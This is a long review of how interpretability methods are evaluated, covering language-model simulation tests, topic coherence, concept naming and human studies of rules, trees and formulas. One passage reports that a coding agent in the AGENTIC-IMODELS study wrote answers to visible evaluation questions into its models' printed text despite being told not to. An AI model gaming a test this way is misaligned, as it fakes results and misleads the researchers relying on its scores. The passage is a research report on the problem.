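*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers, including one that predicts from a biography whether someone is a nurse, a physician or a surgeon. The researchers gave a language model the concepts that mattered for each profession and some biographies with the classifier's answers. The model then had to predict the classifier's answers for new biographies, without explanations. They ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers and explanation methods for about $7, which would be impossible with human participants. One method of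 finding concepts did well on several standard measures but was less useful for predicting the classifier's answers, so the test adds information that those measures don't provide.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to design models that predict well and that a language model can read. The agent repeatedly rewrote a program that learns to predict numbers from a table. After each change, it received one score for how well the program predicted on 65 datasets and another for how well a language model, usually GPT-4o, could answer questions about the resulting model from its printed text alone. The agent used these scores to decide what to try next, typically 50 to 200 times.

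The researchers wrote 200 questions of six kinds:

| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| What does the model predict for this case? | 43 |
| The same for more complicated functions | 37 |
| Which attributes matter, and in which direction? | 32 |
| How does the prediction change if an input changes? | 32 |
| What input would produce this prediction? | 28 |
| How is the model built? | 28 |

For example, one model prints the formula y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. If x₀ is 2 and the others are 0, the prediction is 5.97. It is harder to work backwards from a prediction of 8.95 and find that x₀ must be 3. In the researchers' illustration, the language model answered three questions about a formula like this correctly but failed one that required working backwards.

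Nine runs produced 467 new models, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing ones. They ranked the models' predictions on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The best existing predictor, a neural network called TabPFN, had a rank of 0.16, but the language model could answer only 17% of the questions about it. It could answer 69% of the questions about ordinary linear regression, but that model's predictions ranked in the worse half. One of the new models, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19, and the language model could answer 71% of the questions about it. AI agents that analyse data also did better with ten of the new models. GPT-4o marked their work on 13 research questions, and their average marks rose by 8% to 73%.

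A coding agent that can see the questions may write the answers into the printed text. Singh and colleagues told it not to and showed it only 43 of the questions, keeping 157 for the final scores. Some models still did far better on the visible questions, and the researchers often found the answers in the text those models printed. This was most common with OpenAI's agent Codex at its highest effort setting. Without the suspicious models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65. Results were similar when other language models answered the questions. For future versions, the researchers suggest hiding all the questions from the agent.

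These safeguards don't deal with mismatches between a model's printed text and its predictions. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent designed the printed text separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for instance, can change the slope of its predictions at several points along an attribute's range but prints a single slope for that attribute. If a lender's risk fell with an applicant's age until 40 and then levelled off, a clerk using the single printed slope would get the wrong prediction for many applicants.

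There is little evidence that such scores predict how well people would do. Singh and colleagues say the link to human readers is unclear and leave it to future studies. Poché and colleagues also say that language models can't replace studies with people, though they cite work by De Bona and colleagues in which results from language models and people were highly correlated. LLooM's language model agreed well with people about which texts belonged to a concept, but that task involved reading a text and a question, which is different from working through a formula.

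Even a high correlation would show only that people and language models find the same explanations easier, not that people can use them. A language model can multiply eight inputs by their weights and add the results, but people given the eight-input formula for apartment prices did worse than people given no formula.

These tests also don't measure whether a prediction is sensible. A language model would pass if it correctly calculated the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment.

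## Whether people recognise and agree on discovered concepts

A description that a language model can apply may still mean little to a person. Topic model researchers have tested this with people since 2009. A topic model finds topics in a collection of documents, and each topic assigns a probability to every word. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. People saw the six words in random order and had to pick the one that didn't belong.

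People can easily see that "violin" is the word that doesn't belong in "loan, bank, violin, mortgage, credit, interest". If a topic's five words have nothing obvious in common, people can only guess which word was added, and they will be right one time in six.

Researchers had mostly compared topic models by how well they predicted held-out documents. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted better could have topics that made less sense to people. A pattern can therefore hold in new data without being recognisable to a reader.

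People can find the intruder without naming the topic. Someone can reject "violin" without deciding whether the other words are about banking or buying a house, and two people who both pass might describe the topic differently. The test also uses only the topic's top words, so it has the same weakness as reading the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly.

### Automatic coherence scores

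Tests with people are slow, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. The usual one checks whether a topic's top words occur together more often than chance would predict. For two words a and b, a common version is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a) is the share of documents that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose "loan" and "bank" each occur in 10% of documents. If both occur in 5%, the score is 0.54. If both occur in only 1%, which is what chance predicts, the score is 0. A topic's coherence is the average over all pairs of its top words.

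Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, found that an earlier version of this score matched people's ratings of topics nearly as well as people's ratings matched each other. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) disputed the score's later use in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* They compared an older topic model with newer ones based on neural networks, using the automatic score, human ratings and the intruder test. The automatic score sometimes favoured one model when people's answers showed no clear winner. A formula that worked for the topic models of 2010 may not work for newer ones. CobwebTM's lead over other methods rests on scores of this kind, so it needs a test with people.

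Language models offer another substitute. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is closer to how people use topics. A person reads some of the documents in a topic, decides what category they belong to, and then judges whether other documents fit that category. This is more demanding than finding an intruder, because a person who has misunderstood the topic will struggle to sort the remaining documents. The best language models given the same task were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, though this is a modest standard when people disagree a lot.

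### Naming concepts from a list of words

Atlas is the library of more than 33,000 concepts whose word lists people called recognisable in 55% of responses. To make each list, Madsen and colleagues took the words with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "mortgage" is 20 times as common in passages with the concept as in passages generally, its lift is 20. In this first phase of the test, people also wrote their own name for each list they saw.

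Raters often disagreed about which concepts were recognisable. Everyone who saw a list gave the same verdict, recognisable or not, for 53% of the concepts. Most lists had about three raters, and three people who each said yes at random 55% of the time would be unanimous for 26%, so the raters agreed more often than chance would predict.

In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same lists, without knowing where each name came from.

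| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas (written by a language model) | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A different concept nearby in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

Raters preferred the Atlas name to the human one 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The Atlas name's advantage was about half a point when the word list was fairly clear but only 0.22 points when the list was hard to understand. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model was naming real patterns, since a model that only wrote attractive names should have had the same advantage however clear the list was.

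The results are good evidence that the names are usually better than near misses. But rating a supplied name is the weakest way to test recognition, because the name suggests what to look for in the words. Even names from a different concept had an average rating of 2.72, close to the middle of the scale. Other human evaluations rely on similar judgements. Feldhus and Kopf list studies that measured, among other things, whether people found a description correct, readable or plausible.

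The names from the first phase could have provided a stronger test. If several people who saw only the words had independently written names that meant the same as the Atlas name, it would be hard to argue that the Atlas name had suggested the concept to them. Madsen and colleagues report how far people agreed in their ratings but not in their names. They also point out that the study supports Atlas's general method of naming concepts but doesn't certify each of the 33,000. All of this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which makes Atlas and the language model trained on it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

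### Guessing a prediction from a concept

People can also show that they have understood a concept by using it. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a method called CLVQ-VAE this way in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. The method learns a fixed list of vectors and assigns each word to one of them based on the word's embedding. Words assigned to the same vector form a concept. A sparse autoencoder usually describes each word with several features instead.

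A language model had classified 19 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, the researchers found the word that had most influenced the classification and drew a word cloud of the other words in that word's concept. Fourteen people saw the clouds without the sentences and guessed how the model had classified each sentence. They didn't name the concepts or rate any names.

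People's guesses matched the model's classification 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% of the time with concepts from ordinary clustering. Random guessing would give about 50%. People also agreed with each other more about the CLVQ-VAE clouds (kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for clustering).

For clustering, readers agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.59), but their guesses were barely better than chance. They must often have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same words, so agreement between readers doesn't show that they have understood what the model is doing.

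The model had misclassified about half of the 19 sentences. Garg and colleagues conclude that people could recover its predictions even when it was wrong, but the overall agreement of 78% doesn't establish this. If people matched the model on every sentence it had classified correctly, they would have needed to match it on only 54% to 59% of the others to reach 78%. A word cloud full of "boring" and "awful" also makes the model's prediction easy to guess, even if the words don't form a more specific concept.

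Four language models judged the concepts less favourably. Across several models and datasets, they rated how well each concept explained a prediction, with 1 meaning poor, 2 fair and 3 good. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and clustering 1.68. The judges ranked the methods in much the same order for toxic comments but agreed only weakly for news articles.

### Matching and naming parts of photographs

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, asked people to use concepts and to name them. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts photographs into regions using a program that outlines objects, then groups regions that an image classifier represents in similar ways. A concept for zebras might be a group of regions showing striped legs.

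Forty-one people saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated with sample regions. They had to decide which concept the region belonged to, mark which of the five they could recognise, and describe those in one or two words. The researchers used word embeddings to measure how similar the descriptions were, and compared HU-MCD with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD.

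| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts people said they recognised | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People said they recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Two people's names for the same MCD concept were hardly more similar than their names for two different ones, so several of the concepts probably looked like the same thing, which would explain the poor matching. Asking people only whether they recognised each concept would have hidden this problem and ranked MCD slightly above ACE.

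A single random choice would be right 20% of the time, but the chance level may be higher because people could select up to three concepts when unsure. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises the averages. HU-MCD's advantage is too large for either factor to explain. However, part of it comes from the program that outlines objects, which learned from outlines people drew, so its regions tend to follow boundaries that people already see.

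One of HU-MCD's concepts for the tailed frog consisted of human hands, presumably because people often hold these frogs to photograph them. This concept is easy to recognise and name, and recognising it exposes a possible fault in the classifier.

### Choosing between two lists

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, compared concepts from GPT-4 with concepts from logical reasoning. They used 45 pairs of image groups, such as eight photographs of bakeries and eight of apartment buildings. Each method received only tags for the objects in the photographs and returned seven concepts meant to set the first group apart. The logical program, ECII, linked the tags to Wikipedia's category hierarchy and looked for categories that fitted the first group but not the second. A third list, drawn from three people who had seen the photographs, favoured concepts that more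 than one of them had mentioned.

The researchers showed participants both groups of photographs and two lists, and asked which list better represented what the first group had and the second lacked. After excluding inattentive participants, they had answers from 265 people, who each judged 15 pairs of groups. People chose the human list 69% of the time over GPT-4's and 83% over ECII's. They chose GPT-4's list 63% of the time over ECII's.

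For the bakeries, ECII's list was "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall". GPT-4's list included "bakery shop" and "pastry display", and people preferred it even to the human list, which included "woman". People preferred GPT-4's list to the human list for 8 of the 45 pairs.

Despite its good average, GPT-4 lost to ECII on 12 pairs, some of them badly. When the task was to tell hotel rooms from cockpits, only 11 of 90 people preferred its list. For beauty salons, it listed "public transport". Barua and colleagues suspect that the tags caused this error, since they included words such as "streetcar".

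Asking people to choose between two lists is a slightly harder test than asking them to rate one, because they can reject a vague list for a better one. But they have to pick one even if both are poor. Their choice also doesn't show whether people could use the winning list to sort new photographs, which a detection test would show. People may have preferred "bakery shop" because it names the scene they could already see.

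### How much people agree without a program

If people disagree about which concepts are in the data, no method can match all of them. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how large this disagreement can be. In the study, 20 staff and students in computing-related fields looked at 100 generated images of people at work, each showing a different occupation. They spent about 45 minutes writing down concepts, other than the occupations themselves, that described similarities and differences between the images.

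The 20 participants wrote 698 labels, which two of the researchers merged into 343 distinct concepts. About 60% of these concepts came from only one participant, and none came from all 20. The most common were "male", from 15 people, "female", from 14, and "headwear", from 12. Only 24 concepts came from at least five people, and the average participant named ten that nobody else did.

The exact percentage depends on how finely the researchers divided the concepts. Treating "coffee" and "food" as one concept, for example, would increase agreement. The task was also open-ended, and people should agree more when they all name the same group of cases, as in the tests of Atlas and HU-MCD.

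The participants' lists differed greatly, but nearly all described the images well. Crowd workers judged which of the 343 concepts applied to each image. For 19 of the 20 participants, every image fitted at least one of their concepts. On average, 98% of the images had a combination of a participant's concepts that no other image had. Two people can therefore produce very different lists that are each good enough to search and sort the whole collection.

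This affects how to interpret tests that count the known topics a program finds, such as LLooM's test on congressional bills. A different group of people might have divided the bills differently, so a missing topic isn't always a mistake. It would be fairer to judge a program's list by whether it overlaps with a person's list as much as two people's lists overlap with each other. On Eschner and colleagues' images, a program that found "male", "female" and "headwear" would match most people on those three, but it couldn't be expected to reproduce anyone's full list.

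People will probably agree more about which cases belong to a concept once someone has described it. They agreed fairly well when they applied LLooM's written criteria to texts. A method can therefore aim for descriptions that different people apply in much the same way, even if they wouldn't all have thought of the concept themselves.

People's own lists aren't a perfect standard either. Eleven of the 343 concepts, including tattoos and sirens, weren't in any of the images, so a program should lose points for proposing those concepts. Eschner and colleagues suggest that some participants wrote down things they expected to find.

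The researchers also tested whether a computer could apply people's concepts automatically. They used CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, so its scores measure how well a phrase fits a picture. For the typical participant, these scores were at least moderately related to the correct answers for only about 20% of their concepts, compared with 15 of the 24 most popular concepts. The version of CLIP they used was small and had no extra training for the task. Newer models describe images much better, but Eschner and colleagues considered them too slow for interactive use. The result still suggests a risk that automatic tests work best on the concepts most people would have thought of anyway.

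### Concepts that people don't already have

All these tests favour familiar concepts. A person who sees "loan, bank, mortgage" recognises a subject they already know. If a program discovered a concept nobody had noticed, the evidence for it might look random, and people would give it a low rating or fail to find the intruder.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, by Schut and colleagues, deals with this by teaching people the concept first. The 2023 study used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for concepts without specifying any in advance. They kept a concept only if it met two conditions:

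- It was informative, meaning that another AI system could learn it.
- It was new, judging by a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then had a fixed amount of time to study example positions for the concepts. They saw some of the lines of play AlphaZero had considered, which served as an explanation. All four did better after studying the concepts than before.

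The grandmasters had to apply what they had learned rather than name a concept, rate a name or choose between names, which makes this a stronger test of understanding. Chess makes such a test possible because the researchers can compare a player's move with AlphaZero's. A lender testing a newly discovered concept would have to wait to see whether loans were repaid.

With only four players, the study can show only that such teaching may be possible. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The study compared the players with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from seeing any strong analysis of similar positions. Teaching a second group with AlphaZero positions chosen at random would help separate these explanations.

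The result is also weak evidence about less expert readers. Grandmasters can see what a few positions have in common because they have studied chess for many years. The nearest equivalent for Glyph's unexplained scan concepts would be a radiologist, and a hospital manager might see nothing in the same scans. Even the grandmasters learned from examples and lines of play, so their improvement doesn't show whether they could have put the concepts into words for someone else to check.

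## Whether people can follow rules, trees and tables

Using a rule list or a decision tree is easier than what the grandmasters had to do, because the whole model is on the page and people only have to apply it. They still make mistakes, and how many depends on the model's layout and the question. The main experiments appeared between 2011 and 2021. Among newer studies, Kumar and colleagues counted rules without asking anyone to use them, and Singh and colleagues put their questions to a language model instead of people.

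### Tables against trees and rules

A decision table lists combinations of conditions, with the prediction at the end of each row. The lender's model looks like this:

| Missed payment | Steady job | High debt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | | | default |
| no | yes | | repaid |
| no | no | yes | default |
| no | no | no | repaid |

An empty cell means that the answer doesn't matter, so every applicant fits exactly one row.

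In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, one of the first experiments to compare formats, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. They worked with tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several attributes in a formula. Tables did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence, and the students also voted them the easiest to use.

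Other formats did better in other studies. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes one in which trees worked better than tables for people simulating investment strategies. In another, structured if-then-else text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. The best format may therefore depend on whether the reader starts from a case or from an outcome.

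These comparisons also don't separate the effect of layout from the effect of logic, because a table differs from a list of rules in both. A table puts everything about debt in one column, while a list may have the word "debt" at the start of one line and the end of the next.

Yuan and colleagues tested layout separately by showing everyone the same 18 rules. The rules predicted a person's risk of an invented disease from the levels of eight minerals. One group saw ordinary lines of text. The other three saw the rules with a column for each mineral, with the levels shown as words, small graphics or both. The analysis covered 303 people, with 73 to 78 in each group.

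Some questions started from a case, such as what most of the matching rules predict for a person with high calcium. People who read the rules as ordinary text took just over 40 seconds on average, and people who read them in columns took 18 to 19 seconds less. Other questions started from an outcome, such as which level of magnesium is most common among the rules that predict high risk. Columns saved 7 to 11 seconds on these. Accuracy was high in every group, and the columns changed it by no more than 3 percentage points.

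Lining up the conditions was therefore enough to cut the time for the first kind of question by almost half. This layout probably also explains some of the speed advantage that Huysmans and colleagues found for tables. It may not explain the tables' advantage in accuracy, although Yuan and colleagues' questions were so easy that accuracy had little room to improve.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues found that layout also has a large effect on people's opinions. They showed 52 people pairs of trees and asked which was easier to understand, on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, people preferred a tree drawn as a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. The participants had already answered dozens of questions using that style of diagram, which probably raised its score.

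People also preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with meaningless ones, by 1.54. But familiar names can spoil a test of understanding, because a high score may partly measure what people knew before they saw the model. In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues used real diabetes attributes, such as age and body mass index, and found that people could guess the answers while paying little attention to the rules, so they switched to minerals.

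### Rules that depend on earlier rules

The lender's rule list makes the same predictions as the table:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment, default.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job, repaid.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has high debt, default.
4. Otherwise, repaid.

Classifying one applicant is easy, but understanding a later line is harder, as with the Titanic list. Line 3 seems to predict default for all four applicants with high debt, but it applies only to applicant 7, because line 1 has already classified applicants 4 and 5, and line 2 has classified applicant 2, who repaid.

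To describe the people line 3 covers, the clerk has to reverse both earlier conditions and add them to line 3's own, which gives "no missed payment, no steady job and high debt". For the tenth line of a list, the clerk would have to reverse nine conditions. The table already includes the reversed conditions, so it has nine yes/no entries where the list has three conditions.

Reversing a condition is hard in itself. Piltaver and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate when they checked a statement containing "not" against a tree, and that this effect was larger than the effect of adding leaves or branches. Every "otherwise" in a rule list means that the earlier conditions were not met, which may be part of why rule lists are hard to follow.

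In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the effect of rule order by comparing decision sets, whose rules have no order, with Bayesian rule lists. People were faster and more accurate with decision sets when describing which cases get which prediction.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani trained a random forest, a model that combines many trees, to predict who was at high risk of diabetes. They then made two readable approximations of it, a tree with 31 nodes (questions and end points) and a shorter rule list. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each. On average, the students did at least as well with the tree, even though it was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

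The list caused trouble on a question that required students to realise that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. About 30 students (65%) answered correctly, compared with about 42 (91%) on the corresponding question about the tree. All the students knew how to program, so a hospital manager might find the list even harder.

The experiment doesn't prove that order alone caused the difference, because the tree was a diagram and the list looked like computer code. The two models also contained different conditions, so the researchers had to adapt the questions to each model. In a second test, about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the same students used a tree of 15 nodes and a decision set. On average they again did at least as well with the tree, but the difference wasn't significant. The lack of a significant difference fits the idea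 that ordered rules are harder, though with only three questions the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers about each approximation were true of the original random forest. For four of the diabetes questions, all of the tree's answers were true of the forest, as were three of the list's. A student could therefore read the list correctly and still be wrong about the forest.

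### What slows readers down

The size of a tree matters less than how much of it the reader needs. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to use trees that sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people did the classification task, and 52 of them also did the remaining tasks.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
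| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Work out what would have to change for the animal to be in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The depth of the leaf people had to reach affected their speed most. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16, but it did not affect accuracy. The number of leaves mattered only when the question was not trivial. A question about a leaf near the top is quick to answer even in a large tree, because the reader can ignore the rest. For this reason, Piltaver and colleagues suggest putting the most common and most important cases near the top.

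Classification is the usual test of whether people can follow a model, but it was among the easiest tasks here. On the harder tasks, experts also did better than beginners. People with a doctorate in data mining were right 96% of the time about what would have to change to get a different classification, compared with 83% for students. For unusual properties, the figures were 89% and 64%. A lender's clerks who can apply a tree may therefore not be able to tell a rejected applicant what to change, or find a surprising pattern in the tree.

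Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much different kinds of complexity make decision sets harder to follow. They recruited 600 people online and divided them among six experiments. Each person saw rules about an alien's preferences, some facts about its situation and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The experiments used aliens to keep people from relying on what they already knew. Half of the experiments were about food and half about medicine.

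| Change to the rules | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| One more term in a recommendation | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| One more new concept | 8.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Defining new concepts on separate lines | 15.3 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

At these rates, going from 2 lines to 10 adds about half a minute. The effects of extra terms and repeated conditions are less certain than the others.

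The last row of the table shows the effect of naming a concept. A lender could define "overstretched" as having high debt and no steady job, and then add the rule "if overstretched, default". It could also skip the name and write "if high debt and no steady job, default". People were faster when the rule was written out in full, and they also rated those explanations as better. This surprised Narayanan and colleagues, who had expected names to save time.

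This counts somewhat against methods that aim to give people named concepts, but the experiment put names at a disadvantage. Every question was about a different alien with different rules, so people couldn't get used to a concept. A loan officer who used "overstretched" every day would soon stop looking up the definition.

Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the medical version, longer explanations made people slightly less accurate, while extra concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps by forcing them to slow down and concentrate. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded about a quarter of them, nearly all for failing practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already do the task. Lage and colleagues later extended this work to three tasks and found that repeated terms and the size of the rules can affect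 accuracy and confidence as well as response time.

### When people rate larger models as clearer

People do not always find smaller models easier to understand, even if extra lines slow them down. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students preferred smaller models for a dataset about contact lenses but larger ones for a dataset about labour agreements. Allahyari and Lavesson thought this was because the students knew more about work than about lenses, so the extra steps helped them make sense of the decision.

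Doctors reacted similarly in a 1993 study by Kononenko. They rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short, and preferred a model that showed how much every attribute counted for or against a diagnosis.

Huysmans and colleagues, by contrast, gave people problems to solve and found that they answered less accurately and more slowly as models got larger. The other study asked people for their opinion, so the results don't really contradict each other. A longer model can make a decision seem better justified and also give the reader more chances to make a mistake.

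Opinions and performance did agree in one respect in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, where people took longer over the questions they rated as difficult. But their ratings of whole trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, even though the depth of the relevant leaf had more effect on how quickly they answered. People who rate a whole tree have no particular question in mind, so they can't take that depth into account.

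### Plausible and true

A reader can also follow a rule without believing it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. It gives the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but implausible.

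Programs that learn rules usually select short ones, partly because short rules are less likely to fit chance patterns. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer short rules too. They made 158 pairs, each with a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. For example, one short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. They recruited 258 people online, who made 1,002 judgements about which rule was more plausible.

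People did not significantly prefer the shorter rules in any of the four subjects. For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the longer ones, with a correlation of 0.37 between length and preference. The correlation was 0.20 for the quality of living in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films.

Some people may have misunderstood "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but a rule about cities that are "European and capitals" covers only those that are both. A reader who takes "and" in the first sense will think a longer rule covers more cities. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with entry questions that required people to understand "and" correctly. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The stricter test also changed who took part, since 44% of people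 failed it for mushrooms, compared with 13% before.

Another possible cause is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. In their study, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

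The comparison with rules needs some care, because a longer rule can be more accurate. Three of the four loan applicants with high debt defaulted, but both of those who had also missed a payment did. An extra condition can't make a rule cover more people. In the experiment, though, preferring the longer rule was unjustified because the two rules in a pair performed about equally well.

A longer description may look more convincing without adding any information about who belongs to the group. When formal concept analysis adds high debt to "steady job and missed payment", the description gives a fuller picture of applicant 4, but the evidence is still only that one person.

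People tend to overlook how much evidence supports a rule, even when they are told. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told 40 people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Across all the pairs of rules, people preferred those with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films a rule covered had no significant effect on their preference.

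None of these judgements shows whether a rule is true. Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose subjects in which people could follow the rules but not check them, and asked only which rule seemed more plausible. They also describe earlier work in which people rated rules for picking out cities with a high quality of living. People gave high ratings to a rule about cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics and low ratings to one about cities with at least one music recording and 22 companies, although both rules were good at picking out cities with a high quality of living.

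The diabetes tree contained a real but implausible pattern. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted a lower risk for those diagnosed with certain other problems, such as a fungal nail infection. A doctor told Bastani and colleagues that these problems have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The data offered some support for this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one.

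Someone who took this rule at face value might have concluded that nail infections protect against diabetes, but deleting it as implausible would have lost a useful clue about patients who never see a doctor.

### Whether people learn from a model

In all these experiments, people had the model in front of them. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a more demanding standard in 1988. He distinguished three levels of machine learning:

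- Weak: the program predicts better as it sees more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in a form that people can read.
- Ultra-strong: it can teach this to people, who then perform better than they would have done by studying the data alone.

The last level needs its comparison because people also learn from examples. A test of the lender's model would have one group of clerks study the records of past applicants and another study the rules. Both groups would then judge new applicants without their notes. The rules would meet Michie's standard only if the clerks who studied them did better. The chess study came close to such a test, but it had no group that studied positions without AlphaZero's concepts.

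Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's standard in 2018 with a program that learns logical definitions. They measured how well people applied a definition to new problems, how long they spent studying it and whether they could give it a meaningful name. The concepts were relational, meaning they depended on how things are connected, as "grandparent" does. People who saw only examples could not work out the concept, but those given the program's definition could apply it correctly. Some ideas are therefore hard to discover but easy to use once written down, which is the best case for concept discovery.

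In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues showed that studying rules learned by a program can also make people perform worse. They used such rules to teach people strategies for simple two-player games. They proposed that the rules help only if they are simple enough for a person to absorb and take less mental effort to use than working out a good move from scratch. People who studied rules that met both conditions did significantly better than people who had taught themselves, but those whose rules did not meet both conditions did significantly worse than people who had no help.

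## Whether people can tell when an explanation or prediction is wrong

People who apply a rule perfectly will repeat its mistakes, but they may reject its sound predictions if they distrust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments on apartment prices to test whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes.

### A formula in full view

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were randomly assigned to five groups, one of which had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the other four groups also saw the same model predictions. Those four groups differed only in whether the model used two or eight inputs and whether participants could see its formula. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

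People who were given the short formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, their own price estimates were no closer to those predictions than the estimates of people who were given the eight-input model without its formula. They would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could see the formula did worse than people who could not. The researchers had invented the other, the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. Calling its predicted price a mistake assumes, reasonably, that a third bathroom adds little to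 a one-bedroom home.

In a third experiment, 999 new participants estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. This comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups, and the unusual apartments were no longer always shown last. Still, the result is consistent with the fourth experiment, where a note pointing out the unusual apartment had a similar effect. Both changes encouraged people to look at the apartment itself without teaching them anything more about the model.

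### When the explanation is wrong

The formula in those experiments accurately described a model that was sometimes wrong. Baer and colleagues studied the opposite case, a simulated AI that was always right but whose explanations varied in correctness. They drew random lines on charts and added a peak to one class and a dip to the other. Each explanation highlighted the peak or dip. To make an explanation less correct, they slid the highlighting sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or dip.

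Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 charts, with feedback on each, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

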